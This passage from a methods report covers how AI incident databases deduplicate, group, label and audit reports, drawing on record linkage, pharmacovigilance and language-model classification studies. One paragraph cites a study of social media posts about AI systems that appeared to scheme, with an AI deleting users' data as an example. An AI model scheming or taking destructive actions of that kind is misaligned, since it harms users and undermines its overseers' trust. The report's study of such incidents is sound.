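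Shares can also mislead when analysts compare types of harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and finds that some themes' shares of coverage have grown, some have shrunk and others rise and fall. A theme's share can shrink even as its number of incidents grows, because another theme, such as deepfakes, is growing faster.

Usage is a better denominator where companies publish it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, compared an index of incidents with one of AI use and found that use was rising substantially faster. That is encouraging, and the result held under many changes to the method. But the incident index combines AIID harms, misuse that companies blocked, and lawsuits, so a company that got better at catching misuse would raise the index while preventing harm. The usage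 index has a similar problem because it combines user numbers, the amount of text processed, and spending.

An AI database can make such comparisons easier by publishing separate totals for realised harms, near harms and demonstrated flaws, along with a range for the number of people affected. It should also state which version of its counting rules each record follows. The CVE Program does not apply new rules to old records, which keeps identifiers stable but can leave a break in the totals. After changing its rules, a database could recount a random sample of older records under the new ones. If 200 old records became 260, researchers would know that the new rules alone raise the count by about 30%, and could allow for this when comparing totals across the change.

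## Finding reports that describe the same event

Once editors have decided what one record stands for, they still have to find the reports that belong to it. The 17 reports on the warehouse accident had no shared identifier, so somebody had to notice that an article about a can falling off a shelf and another about a robot puncturing a can described the same event on the same morning in New Jersey.

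Editors can do this from memory while a database is small. Larger databases need software, which usually works in five steps:

1. Narrow the candidates to a few records that could plausibly match.
2. Score each remaining pair.
3. Join the pair, keep it apart or send it to a person.
4. Let the person settle the doubtful cases.
5. Store each merge so that somebody can undo it.

### Narrowing the candidates

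Checking every record in a collection of *n* against every other means comparing *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID in spring 2026, which make about 1.07 million pairs. AIM's 14,530 entries make about 105.6 million, or 99 times as many pairs from ten times as many entries. At one minute per pair, an editor would need about nine working years for the AIID and nearly 900 for AIM.

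Checking one new report takes far less work than comparing every pair of records, because it needs only one comparison per existing record. The total number of pairs matters when editors search a whole collection for duplicates they missed earlier.

Computers can make simple comparisons quickly enough, but the number of false matches grows with the number of pairs. A test that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce about one false match in the AIID and more than 100 in AIM.

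Most matching systems therefore use a step called blocking to rule out most pairs without a full comparison. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) describes this step. An AI database might compare only reports that name the same company and date the event to the same few months.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI systems that appeared to scheme, used a rule of this kind on 895 posts. Software first grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups about the same product and the same action, such as Claude deleting data, if they fell within 60 days of each other and their texts were similar enough. The researchers checked 14 viral incidents by hand because those had the most copies. They acknowledge that the method could miss duplicates and could also merge separate incidents. For example,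 if two customers lost files to the same product in the same month, the method could count both losses as one incident.

Blocking also misses any duplicate that breaks the rule, such as an article that says "Meta" where the record says "Facebook". *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of AI incident news in several languages, reduced this risk by searching twice. For each report, it retrieved the 150 others with the most similar full text and the 150 with the most similar extracted facts, such as the people involved, the system, the cause and the result. It kept a pair for the next step if either search found it.

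### Weighing agreements and disagreements

The classical way to score a pair comes from the geneticist Howard Newcombe. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned it into a mathematical theory in 1969, and many systems still use it, according to *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020). Each field, such as the date or the place, adds to the score if the two reports agree on it and subtracts if they differ:

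*weight if the field agrees = log₂(m ÷ u)*

*weight if the field differs = log₂((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u))*

Here *m* is how often the field agrees when two reports describe the same event, and *u* is how often it agrees when they describe different events. These invented values show how it works:

| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 95% | 5% | +4.2 | −4.2 |
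| Town | 90% | 0.1% | +9.8 | −3.3 |
| Date, to within a day | 80% | 0.2% | +8.6 | −2.3 |
| Number of people hurt | 50% | 5% | +3.3 | −0.9 |

If two reports on the bear-repellent accident agree on the company, town and date, but one says 17 people went to hospital and the other says 24, the weights add up to 21.7. Each point doubles the odds of a match, so this evidence is between three and four million times more likely if the reports describe the same event than if they describe different ones. If only one pair in 100,000 is a true match, the odds are roughly 35 to 1 that these two reports match.

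An article about another Amazon warehouse, in a different town and month, also describes 24 people being hurt. Comparing it with one of those reports gives a total of 1.9, which leaves the odds at more than 25,000 to 1 against a match. Reports of different events share a company and a number of victims by chance too often for this to be strong evidence of a match, even if it looks striking to a reader.

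Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, but they often aren't. Nearly all Tesla crash incidents involve the company's driver-assistance systems, so two reports that agree on "Tesla" will usually also agree on the type of system. Counting both agreements in full makes the software overestimate the probability that the reports describe the same event.

### What drug safety has learned

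The World Health Organization's VigiBase holds 44 million reports of suspected side effects from medicines and vaccines. A doctor, a patient and a manufacturer may all report the same case. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) gives a duplicate rate of 2.5% for VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 that had enough detail to check. The rate was 11% for reports taken from published articles. These are the most similar to AI incident reports because many organisations read the same article and each file a separate report.

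For over a decade, a program called vigiMatch has searched VigiBase for duplicate reports. It compares two reports only if they share a drug and a broad class of side effect, and it gives each pair a score. A match on a rarely reported drug adds more to the score than a match on paracetamol, and missing information adds nothing. On one large machine, vigiMatch compares about a billion pairs a second.

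Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, tested a new version against the old one. They measured precision, the share of flagged pairs that really were duplicates, and recall, the share of known duplicates that the program found. Recall varied between the sets of known duplicates that drug regulators and other centres supplied:

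| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Old, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| New, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| New, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

The new program checked 20.5 billion random pairs of drug reports and flagged 100 as duplicates. Of these, 46 were false matches, or about one for every 450 million pairs checked. Precision was only 54% despite this low error rate because true duplicates are so rare among all possible pairs.

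The old version failed badly in some countries. In one African country with 19,042 reports, it flagged 42,933 pairs, and removing the suspected duplicates would have deleted 5,679 reports, or 30% of the total. A doctor on the team checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no duplicates at all. (With a sample that small, up to about 18% of the flagged pairs could still have been genuine.)

This happened because the program used worldwide figures to judge how rare a drug was, so two patients taking a medicine that was common in their country but rare elsewhere looked like the same patient. The program also gave extra points when both reports came from a country that sends few reports. The new version uses each country's rates. It flagged 409 pairs there, and six of the 15 that the doctor checked were duplicates.

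An AI database could make the same mistake with the AIID's cluster of records from Kosovo. If two records in the cluster both mention Kosovo and an AI-generated political video, that is almost no evidence that they describe the same event, because records in the cluster generally share both details. The database could still treat the match as strong evidence because few reports worldwide mention both.

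Missing details can also make different events look like duplicates. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, used a much simpler rule, treating reports as duplicates if they were identical or nearly identical across nine fields. This cut VigiBase from 42.4 to 39.5 million reports, and the main US database of drug side effects from 26.3 to 20.3 million. But they counted a field left blank in both reports as a match, so two reports with few details could easily count as duplicates. The vigiMatch rule is safer for AI incidents, where "unknown" is a common value, because two articles both omitting the model's version isn't evidence that they describe the same incident.

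### Comparing texts by meaning

Match weights need structured fields, but most AI incident reports arrive as plain text. A *text embedding* is a long list of numbers that a language model produces from a passage, trained so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can treat each list as an arrow and measure the angle between two of them. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*:

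*similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)*

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but for the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the fraction is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the arrows point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the fraction is zero.

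*An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration tested duplicate detection on side-effect reports. Reviewers had already sorted 2,297 reports by hand and found 237 groups of duplicates. Structured fields were a weak guide, since only 16% of the groups agreed on all seven fields that the team compared. The written accounts in duplicates were much more alike, with a median similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.48 for random pairs of other reports. A similarity cutoff of 0.72 caught 96% of duplicates and wrongly matched 6% of the other pairs.

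The result was worse when the team compared only reports from the same safety review, which concern the same drugs and the same side effect. The median for non-duplicates rose to 0.67, and a cutoff of 0.76 caught 92% of duplicates but wrongly matched 30% of non-duplicates.

This harder test is closer to the task of matching reports in an AI database, because blocking removes the easy pairs and leaves reports on the same subject. Without blocking, even the 6% rate would produce more than six million false matches across AIM's 105.6 million pairs. Embeddings are good at finding candidates, but a fixed cutoff should not determine the final matches. Two articles about different Tesla crashes can easily resemble each other more than a first news story resembles a court report written two years later about the same crash.

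### The test on the AI Incident Database

Russo and colleagues tried embeddings on the AIID itself. They took a copy of the database from October 2024 and removed the "issues", which left 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. For each of 475 test reports, the software ranked the incidents by how well they matched, and the team checked whether the correct one was near the top:

| Method | Correct incident in top 3 | In top 10 |
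|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| Word matching with added queries (BM25+T5) | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| Cross-encoder (quora-roberta-base) | 51.3% | 74.1% |
| Cross-encoder (ms-marco-MiniLM-L4-v2) | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| Embeddings (multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1) | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| Embeddings (all-mpnet-base-v2) | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Embeddings (multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1) | 98.2% | 99.0% |

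BM25 scores texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. T5 is a language model that writes likely search queries to help match texts. A cross-encoder reads both texts together and returns a single score. Cross-encoders usually compare texts more accurately than embeddings do, so their weak results here may be due to how the team trained or used them.

The best model's score fell to 77.2% when it was given only titles. The length of the description hardly mattered, and scores were slightly higher for reports with shorter descriptions (98.9% against 97.3%).

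These results are good enough to help an editor, who could read three suggestions instead of searching 815 incidents, but not to justify filing reports automatically. The study's score based on how high the correct incident ranked implies that the top suggestion was right 94% to 95% of the time, so accepting it without checking would misfile about one report in 20.

A bigger gap in the test is that every report belonged to an incident already on the list, so the study never measured whether the software could recognise a new incident. The AIID had 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, so about one report in five was the first for its incident. The software would still rank an existing incident first for those reports. If editors accepted the top suggestion for 100 typical reports, about 21 suggestions would be wrong because the incident was new, and another four because the software chose the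 wrong incident. A similarity cutoff could let the software return "none of these", but the study did not test one.

The 98.2% is probably also too high for reports that do belong to an existing incident. The team fine-tuned the embedding models on 75% of the reports and tested them on others from the same collection. Incidents averaged nearly five reports each, so the models had often trained on other articles about the event being tested, perhaps even reprints of the same story. Word matching had no such training, so the gap between 58.4% and 98.2% does not show how much embeddings alone contribute. Editors had also written the incident descriptions after reading the reports, whereas a description of a recent event may rest on a single early article.

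Russo and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to real use. They put the training reports in time order and trained the model on the earliest 571, then on the earliest 1,142, and so on:

| Training reports | Correct incident in top 3 | In top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 571 | 92.1% | 97.5% |
| 1,142 | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,713 | 88.3% | 93.1% |
| 2,284 | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| 2,855 | 95.3% | 97.5% |

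The model in the last row was trained on about as many reports as the one in the main experiment, but it missed the correct incident 4.7% of the time instead of 1.8%. Russo and colleagues describe the trend as a consistent improvement, yet accuracy fell by almost six points at the third step, and they do not explain why. They give no margin of error, so it is hard to tell a real effect from an unlucky training run. For an editor who can look through ten suggestions, the model trained on the earliest 571 reports did as well as the one trained on all of them, which is encouraging for small databases.

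### Turning pairs into groups

A database that sorts thousands of reports from scratch has to turn matched pairs into groups. If it puts reports A, B and C together whenever A matches B and B matches C, it can join unrelated events. For example, A might describe a deepfake of a politician and C a deepfake used to steal money, while B is an article that mentions both. Every further article that mentions several events can add more unrelated events to the group.

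In an early trial, the RiskNet team applied this rule, and the software put more than 260,000 of the 264,776 AI incident news reports into a single group, as if they all described one event.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues switched to a stricter rule, under which a report joins a group only if it matches every report already there. The largest group then had 151 reports. They tested the method on reports from the AIID and AIAAIC whose incidents were already known. It found 82% of the pairs that described the same incident, but only 51% of the pairs it flagged actually did. The strict rule made up for many of these errors, and the final groups overlapped closely with the real incidents, scoring 0.895 out of 1 on average.

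The strict rule instead splits reports of the same incident into separate groups. The software produced 476 groups for 351 real incidents, an excess of 36%. If it correctly matches two reports of the same incident 82% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a fifth report has only a 46% chance of matching all four reports already in its group. The mistakes are probably not independent, which would explain why the excess wasn't larger. Incident counts based on such groups are therefore likely to be too high.

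The team also excluded articles about AI risks in general, because they have no particular event to match. This would help AIM, where general articles inflated the count of chatbot self-harm cases. But the filter recognized only 76% of the articles that did describe a specific event and excluded the rest.

### How the OECD's monitor groups events

AIM's language model compares each new event with only the ten existing entries whose summaries have the most similar embeddings. This keeps the cost down, but the model cannot choose an entry outside those ten. The correct entry is most likely to be missed for common types of incident. There were 77 entries about chatbots and self-harm in a single year, for example, so the correct one could easily fall outside the top ten. AIM also writes each summary when it first adds an entry, so the summary may lack later details that would have helped with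 the match.

AIM's four-day window for adding articles to an event causes further splits. Comparing later articles with existing summaries should catch some of them, but a report on a lawsuit may have little in common with a report on the original accident. Mengesha and colleagues point out that news about one incident often continues for months or years, so they expect the window to have a real effect on AIM's counts.

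The OECD's methodology puts the output at around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and at an average of 30 in another. AIM's public total rose by about 23 a day in autumn 2026, so the lower figure is probably out of date. The methodology gives no error rate for the grouping.

A longer window would reduce the splitting but not end it, because some lawsuits take years. Rerunning the grouping every few months and comparing entries by the date of the harm, not the date of the news, would work better. Allmendinger and colleagues did something similar when they pooled three databases. They told a language model to group reports of the same occurrence with reports of any response to it, such as an investigation, and to keep similar harms by different companies separate.

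### When a person should decide

Allmendinger and colleagues told the model to keep records apart when it was unsure, because a missed duplicate leaves an extra record but "a wrong merge erases an incident". This is usually right. Two records of one event appear together in a search, so a reader can notice them. After a false merge, one event no longer appears under its own date or company, and few people will think to look for it. The merged record may also attribute a failure to the wrong company. If two flaws are merged in a flaw database, developers might fix one and believe they had fixed both.

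False merges can also lead to more false merges. A record that describes two events resembles reports on either one, so more articles get merged into it.

For someone who only wants a total, missing a duplicate is as bad as wrongly merging two reports, since the first adds a record and the second removes one. Missed duplicates can do more damage if there are many of them. Kiguba and colleagues cite a set of 141 US reports linking the drug quinine to a blood disorder, of which 28 were duplicates.

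Editors can use the costs of these mistakes to decide which pairs need a person. Let *p* be the probability that two reports describe the same event, *F* the cost of a false merge, *D* the cost of a missed duplicate and *R* the cost of a review. Merging automatically costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, and keeping the reports apart costs *p* × *D*. If the reviewer is always right, a review is the cheapest choice when:

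*R ÷ D < p < 1 − R ÷ F*

Suppose a review takes five minutes, a missed duplicate does harm worth 20 minutes of work, and a false merge does harm worth 200 minutes. A person should then review any pair of reports with a 25% to 97.5% probability of describing the same event. The software can keep pairs below that range separate and merge those above it.

These figures are guesses, but they show how the best policy changes as a database gets busier. When queues are longer, each review delays more of the other work. On these figures, once a review takes more than about 18 minutes, including that delay, it is never worth doing, and the best policy is to merge reports automatically when the probability that they match is above 91%, which is *F* ÷ (*F* + *D*). For a user who cares only about totals, *F* equals *D* and the cutoff drops to 50%. A database could publish the probabilities of its doubtful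 matches and let researchers choose their own cutoff.

This works only if the software produces real probabilities. A cosine similarity of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of a match. Editors can estimate the actual chance by checking a few hundred pairs at different levels of similarity and counting the duplicates. They should repeat the check for each major type of incident, because vigiMatch's worldwide figures worked badly in individual countries.

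Reviewers make mistakes too. The two people who labelled pairs in the vigiMatch study had an agreement score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which reviewers had wrongly dismissed real duplicates because a simpler program had sent them so many false ones. Sending every doubtful pair to a reviewer is a bad idea if most of the pairs aren't duplicates.

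AI incident and flaw databases are still small enough for a lot of human review. At 30 new entries a day and five minutes each, one person could compare every new AIM entry with its ten nearest neighbours in two and a half hours a day. AIM would keep its speed if it published entries immediately and had somebody check the grouping the next day.

### Keeping a merge reversible

A merge should link reports without deleting or rewriting any of them. The database keeps each report's original text and stores the link separately, with its date, the score and the name of the person or program that made it. If two records become one, the retired identifier should redirect readers to the remaining one. An editor who finds a mistake can remove the link and restore both records.

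Easy repairs also save reviewers' time. If they cut the time lost to a false merge from 200 minutes to 50, the threshold at which the software can merge reports without review falls from 97.5% to 90%.

Duplicates are worth keeping because one report may contain details the others lack. For this reason, the FDA's reviewers combine details from all the duplicates into a single case, according to Janiczak and colleagues. The AIID keeps all 17 reports on the warehouse accident, so readers can still learn about the 30 injured workers its summary leaves out.

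Some pairs of reports describe separate but related events, such as two crashes that involve the same version of a car's software. Barrett and colleagues labeled such pairs "otherwise related". An AI database could store this relationship as its own kind of link, so that editors can connect two events without merging them.

Undoing a merge gets harder with time. Reports that arrived after the merge may belong to either event, so an editor has to sort them by hand. Anyone who copied the merged record also needs to hear about the change.

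## Adding severity, cause and other details to records

After editors group the reports, each record still needs details such as how serious the harm was, what caused it and what kind of system failed. A central team of analysts can add these details, as the NVD's team tried to do for every record until 2026. Whoever submits the record can also supply them, or software can fill them in.

| Who adds the details | Cost to the database | Typical error | Who can correct it |
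|---|---|---|---|
| Central analysts | About an hour per record at the NVD | Late or blank fields, and worst-case guesses where a source says little | The analysts, if they notice or somebody tells them |
| The submitter | Almost nothing | Missing or incomplete values, or values that suit the submitter | Usually only the submitter |
| Software | Probably less than a dollar per record | A plausible guess where "unknown" would be right | Whoever runs the software |

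The NVD's audits show what submitters get wrong. In July 2026, its analysts compared the weakness types VulnCheck had entered on 40 records with the ones they would have chosen. Only 25 of 42 types (59.5%) matched, according to NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026). The analysts often attributed mismatches to VulnCheck leaving out a type or not using a more specific one that existed.

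AI incident databases can expect even less from submitters, who are mostly passing on an article they read. The company that runs the system knows far more, and in software security such companies now have a way to contribute. Since April 2026, a supplier has been able to add its own statement to a CVE record about a component that someone else made, a change Siemens had campaigned for. The supplier names its product, describes how it relates to the faulty component and states whether the flaw affects the product, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026).

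An AI flaw database could copy this. If a flaw turns up in a widely used language model, every company with a product built on that model could state whether its own safeguards stop the problem. Outsiders would struggle to find this out, and collecting the statements would take the database's staff almost no work. The companies would have an obvious stake in the answer, so the database should show it as their claim and not as an established fact.

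### How CISA adds to other people's records

When the NVD fell behind in 2024, CISA started a project called Vulnrichment to add missing details to CVE records. CISA became the first outside organisation with permission to do this, as heise's *CVEs* explains. CISA's guide to the project, for people who already use CVE Program data, sets out the procedure:

1. An analyst answers three quick questions about each new vulnerability. Has anyone published or used a working attack? Can attackers automate it? Would it give them partial or total control?
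2. If a working attack exists, attackers can automate it or it gives them total control, the analyst looks for enough evidence to add a severity score, a weakness type or a product name.
3. CISA adds only values that the CNA left out. They go into a separate part of the record under CISA's name, and the CNA's own part stays as it was.
4. If the CNA later supplies a value of its own, CISA deletes the one it had added.

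The quick questions are the best part of the design because analysts can use them to decide which records merit an hour of work. CISA also keeps its additions separate, so users always know whose judgement they are reading.

AI databases should not copy the last step. As the CVE Program says, this step reduces duplicate and conflicting data, but it also removes a second opinion. If an outside analyst rated a chatbot's failure as severe and the company that makes the chatbot then entered "minor", CISA's rule would remove the outside rating. An AI database should keep both ratings, since the company in an incident record usually has more to lose than a CNA does.

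Anyone can use a public page to propose corrections to CISA's values. The security company Volerion proposed more than 50, covering hundreds of vulnerabilities, and says in *Why I spend my nights correcting CISA's vulnerability data* that CISA changed its rating every time. In one case, CISA had rated a flaw in a storage device as open to attack over a network, although the attacker first had to plug in a USB stick. Another rating mixed two different attacks by assuming both that the attacker already had an account and that a victim had to open a file, when either would have been enough.

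Volerion sells a competing data feed and reported only the ratings it thought were wrong, so its perfect success rate is weak evidence of how many of CISA's ratings are wrong. The corrections do show that outsiders can get errors fixed when a database works in public.

Volerion has software set out each step of an attack, then calculates the severity rating from those steps by fixed rules instead of asking a language model for it. An AI incident database could similarly have a model extract how many people were hurt and how badly, along with the sentence that supports each fact, and use a published rule to turn those facts into a severity level. If an editor corrected a wrong number, the database could then recalculate the severity level.

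### Four taxonomies for AI incidents

The AIID lets several groups classify its incidents in different ways, on the assumption that reasonable people will disagree about the right categories. Four taxonomies matter most. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed one, researchers connected with the AIID developed the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, and the other two come from MIT. The last column of this table shows how each would probably treat the bear-repellent accident:

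| Taxonomy | What it classifies | The warehouse accident |
|---|---|---|
| CSET harm | Whether harm was tangible (observable injury, loss or damage) or intangible, whether it has happened, and its type | Tangible harm to people's health that has happened |
| GMF | What the system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault caused the failure | Handling stock; technology and fault unknown |
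| MIT causal | Whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment | An AI, by accident, after deployment |
| MIT domain | The kind of risk, in seven domains and 24 subdomains | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

CSET's taxonomy and MIT's domains mainly describe what went wrong for people, while GMF and MIT's causal taxonomy describe why it went wrong. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a database can use all four at once because they record different information.

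None of these taxonomies has a reliable label for every incident in the AIID. When Paeth and colleagues counted, 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. People had added the labels by hand, and neither set covered much more than a quarter of the incidents. CSET's was also meant to illustrate what annotation could do, not to cover every incident.

A deeper problem with GMF is that many incidents involve no technical fault. A deepfake generator that produces a convincing fake of a politician is working as designed. The share of incidents without a technical fault has probably grown. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline*, systems for generating video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, and the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025.

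The MIT labels come closest to full coverage because software assigns them. According to the timeline page, they cover every incident in the AIID, but Sidhu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had applied any of the taxonomies to the full database. These accounts may differ partly because the AIID keeps adding incidents after each run of the software. Even with full coverage, the labels' accuracy would depend on the software, and the AIID still calls its description of the MIT taxonomy provisional.

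Taxonomies also go out of date as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy of AI methods written before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would put most current incidents under "other". Revising the taxonomy fixes this but leaves older records with outdated labels.

### When nobody knows the answer

Paeth and colleagues, who had edited the AIID or built its taxonomies, looked for incidents that were hard to handle under the database's rules and grouped the difficulties. Some concerned dates and repeated failures. A more basic difficulty was that facts about an incident may be unavailable.

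Editors working from news articles rarely learn which model a company used or how it set up the system. The company may not know everything either, because users can customise a language model or feed it their own documents, and the logs may be incomplete or destroyed. Mandatory reporting would therefore fill only some of the gaps.

**Cause.** Saying that an AI system caused a harm means that the harm would not have happened without it, which nobody can check directly. For example, someone who falls ill after following a chatbot's bad medical advice might have found the same advice on a website.

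It is often unclear how many people a system affected, and the extent of intangible harm is even harder to judge. An annotator may be unable to tell whether a biased system violated anyone's rights or only could have.

To record uncertainty, GMF annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", copy the passage that supports it and write down their reasoning. Other experts can later upgrade or downgrade the label. CSET repeatedly revised its definitions and examples to reduce disagreement between annotators. This helped, but some disagreement remained, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

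In the warehouse accident, for example, an annotator could have entered "can fell from a shelf" as a potential cause on the first day, along with the supporting sentence from the news report. A day later, after investigators found that a machine had punctured the can, someone could have entered that as the known cause and kept the old entry for comparison.

Paeth and colleagues did not measure how often each kind of uncertainty occurs, or whether marking labels as "potential" makes conclusions more accurate. Still, the marking is easy to adopt, and software can do it too.

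### How the OECD's monitor labels the news

AIM filters events in two stages to avoid running its more expensive model on all of them. According to the OECD, GPT-4o mini does the first filtering and GPT-4o labels the events that remain. Both read only a summary of each event, whereas the vote among articles uses their full text. A third model, o3-mini, fills in the other fields.

The filtering has to be extremely accurate because most AI news is harmless. Suppose that 25 of a day's 1,000 AI events are real incidents or hazards, and that the models find all of them but also let through 1% of the other 975. AIM would gain about 35 entries, and about ten of them would be wrong. If GPT-4o mini wrongly discards an event, the error is harder to notice because there is no entry for a reader to question. The OECD would have to check a sample of discarded events to estimate how many real incidents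 and hazards were missed.

Voting corrects some mistakes, since a model that misreads one article may read the next two correctly. But it is the wrong way to decide whether harm has occurred, because two articles published before anyone knew about an injury can outvote one that correctly reports it. A person should review any event where one article reports harm but most do not.

Splitting the work between models can also make a record contradict itself. In AIM's Hyderabad entry, the summary described fraud but the explanation stated that there was no harm, possibly because the label and the summary came from different steps. Software could compare the fields and send mismatches to an editor.

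AIM writes an entry's summary only once, when it creates the entry, and this affects the other fields too. An entry created on the day of the warehouse accident would probably have given a fall from a shelf as the cause, and AIM would have added the next day's corrected articles without changing the summary. The OECD says it does not independently verify the information AIM takes from the news.

### How the MIT tracker rates severity

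*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the MIT tracker makes two requests to a language model for each incident. In the first, the model reads all the reports, summarises the incident, lists the harms and chooses categories from the MIT taxonomies. In the second, the model receives only the list of harms and rates the severity of each type of harm, such as physical injury or damage to democratic norms. Mylius separated the two requests because commentary in the articles had been distorting the severity ratings.

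This stops a columnist's outrage from raising the severity rating, but the second step can't account for harms that the first step missed. If the list of harms omits the 30 warehouse workers who were treated at the scene, as the AIID's summary does, the rating will omit them too.

The tool saves a short justification for every choice, so a reader can compare it with the articles. It also rates whether the reports contained enough information to classify the incident. In most cases Mylius could see from the justification where the reasoning had gone wrong.

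Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few were much further off. Each incident had ratings for ten types of harm, so the share of all ratings that differed could be as low as about 2%, if only one was off in each affected incident. Mylius doesn't say how many incidents the checks covered. Ratings based on quantities such as money lost differed less often than those that depended on interpretation.

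The human could also have been the one who was wrong, and a later test suggests that this was often possible.

### Tests of newer models

In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot test of eight models. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, using the same reports and instructions as the models. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a classification for each incident, which served as the answer key.

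The reviewers disagreed a lot before that discussion. The team measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. Agreement was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU AI Act's risk levels, which run from minimal to unacceptable.

Several models agreed with the answer key on severity, MIT domain and MIT causal labels at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. The legal risk level was much harder to label. Four of the eight models did worse than chance, and their mistaken ratings were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

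The team then had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the explanations behind the wrong answers and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With these added, Opus 4.6 reached the reviewers' level on every taxonomy. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time. Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, did so 69% of the time, even though it had been one of the best at matching the answer key on severity.

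The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that software has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline". One reason to doubt this is that the team improved the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final score, so the score partly reflects tailoring to those cases. The team plans to hold back some incidents in its next study for this reason.

The comparison also favours the models. Suppose two reviewers are each right 80% of the time, make their errors independently, and never give the same wrong answer. They will agree on 64% of incidents. A model that is right 64% of the time will match a perfect answer key just as often, so it will reach the "human baseline" despite being less accurate than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare how often the model and a third reviewer each match the answer key.

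Other researchers have also tested software on the cases they used to develop it. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to identify which job tasks AI incidents involved. The model's agreement with people on 100 incidents initially fell short of the target. After the team rewrote the instructions, agreement on the same 100 rose to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. That score is impressive, but testing the new instructions on a second set of 100 incidents would have been much better.

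Comparing labels from several models is an easy way to find doubtful ones. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to separately classify 6,639 records against a list of security weaknesses, and treated disagreement between them as a sign of ambiguity. Most of the records were software advisories, and only 342 came from AIAAIC. The study reports that its results are less reliable for the AIAAIC cases, partly because those cases read like journalism rather than engineering. Good results on CVE records may therefore not carry over to AI incidents.

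That study also let the models label a report "out of scope" when no category fitted, such as a report of a biased hiring tool in a list of security flaws. Every AI taxonomy needs this option, or the software will classify a deepfake as a technical fault.

Models can make the same mistake because they learned from much of the same text, so the database's maintainers also have to check a sample of the labels that all the models agree on.

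### How many labels to check

A database can estimate its error rate by having people relabel a random sample. If a share *p* of a sample of *n* records is wrong, the margin of error is:

*margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)*

A multiplier of 1.96 gives a range that contains the true error rate in about 95 of 100 such samples. For a sample of 200 records with an error rate of 20%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 14.5% and 25.5%.

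| Records checked | Margin if 20% are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25 points |
| 50 | 11 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |
| 800 | 2.8 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many records. The size of the database hardly matters, so 200 records would tell the OECD almost as much about AIM as they would tell the AIID about its much smaller collection. The top row shows why a pilot with ten incidents can't separate good models from slightly better ones. (The formula is only approximate for samples that small.)

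The NVD's audits are small enough for sampling error to affect their conclusions. VulnCheck scored 59.5% on weakness types, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so its true rate could be from 45% to 74%. The NVD awards a higher grade at 70%, and this sample can't show whether VulnCheck qualifies. For severity, VulnCheck matched the analysts on 77.8% of metrics in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/16/2026* (2026) and on 81.6% a month later. Each figure has a margin of error of more than four points, so the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

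The formula assumes that the audit meets certain conditions. The sample must be random, and checkers should choose their own label before seeing the software's, because people tend to accept a reasonable suggestion. Two people should also label some of the records independently. If they disagree on 20% of them, a 20% disagreement between the software and a person may not mean that the software is worse than a person.

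An overall rate can also hide serious errors. If the software misses a death in 1% of records, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no such case. If a sample includes only 20 medical incidents, the estimate for medicine has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Database staff should check extra records where a mistake would do the most damage, and report those results separately.

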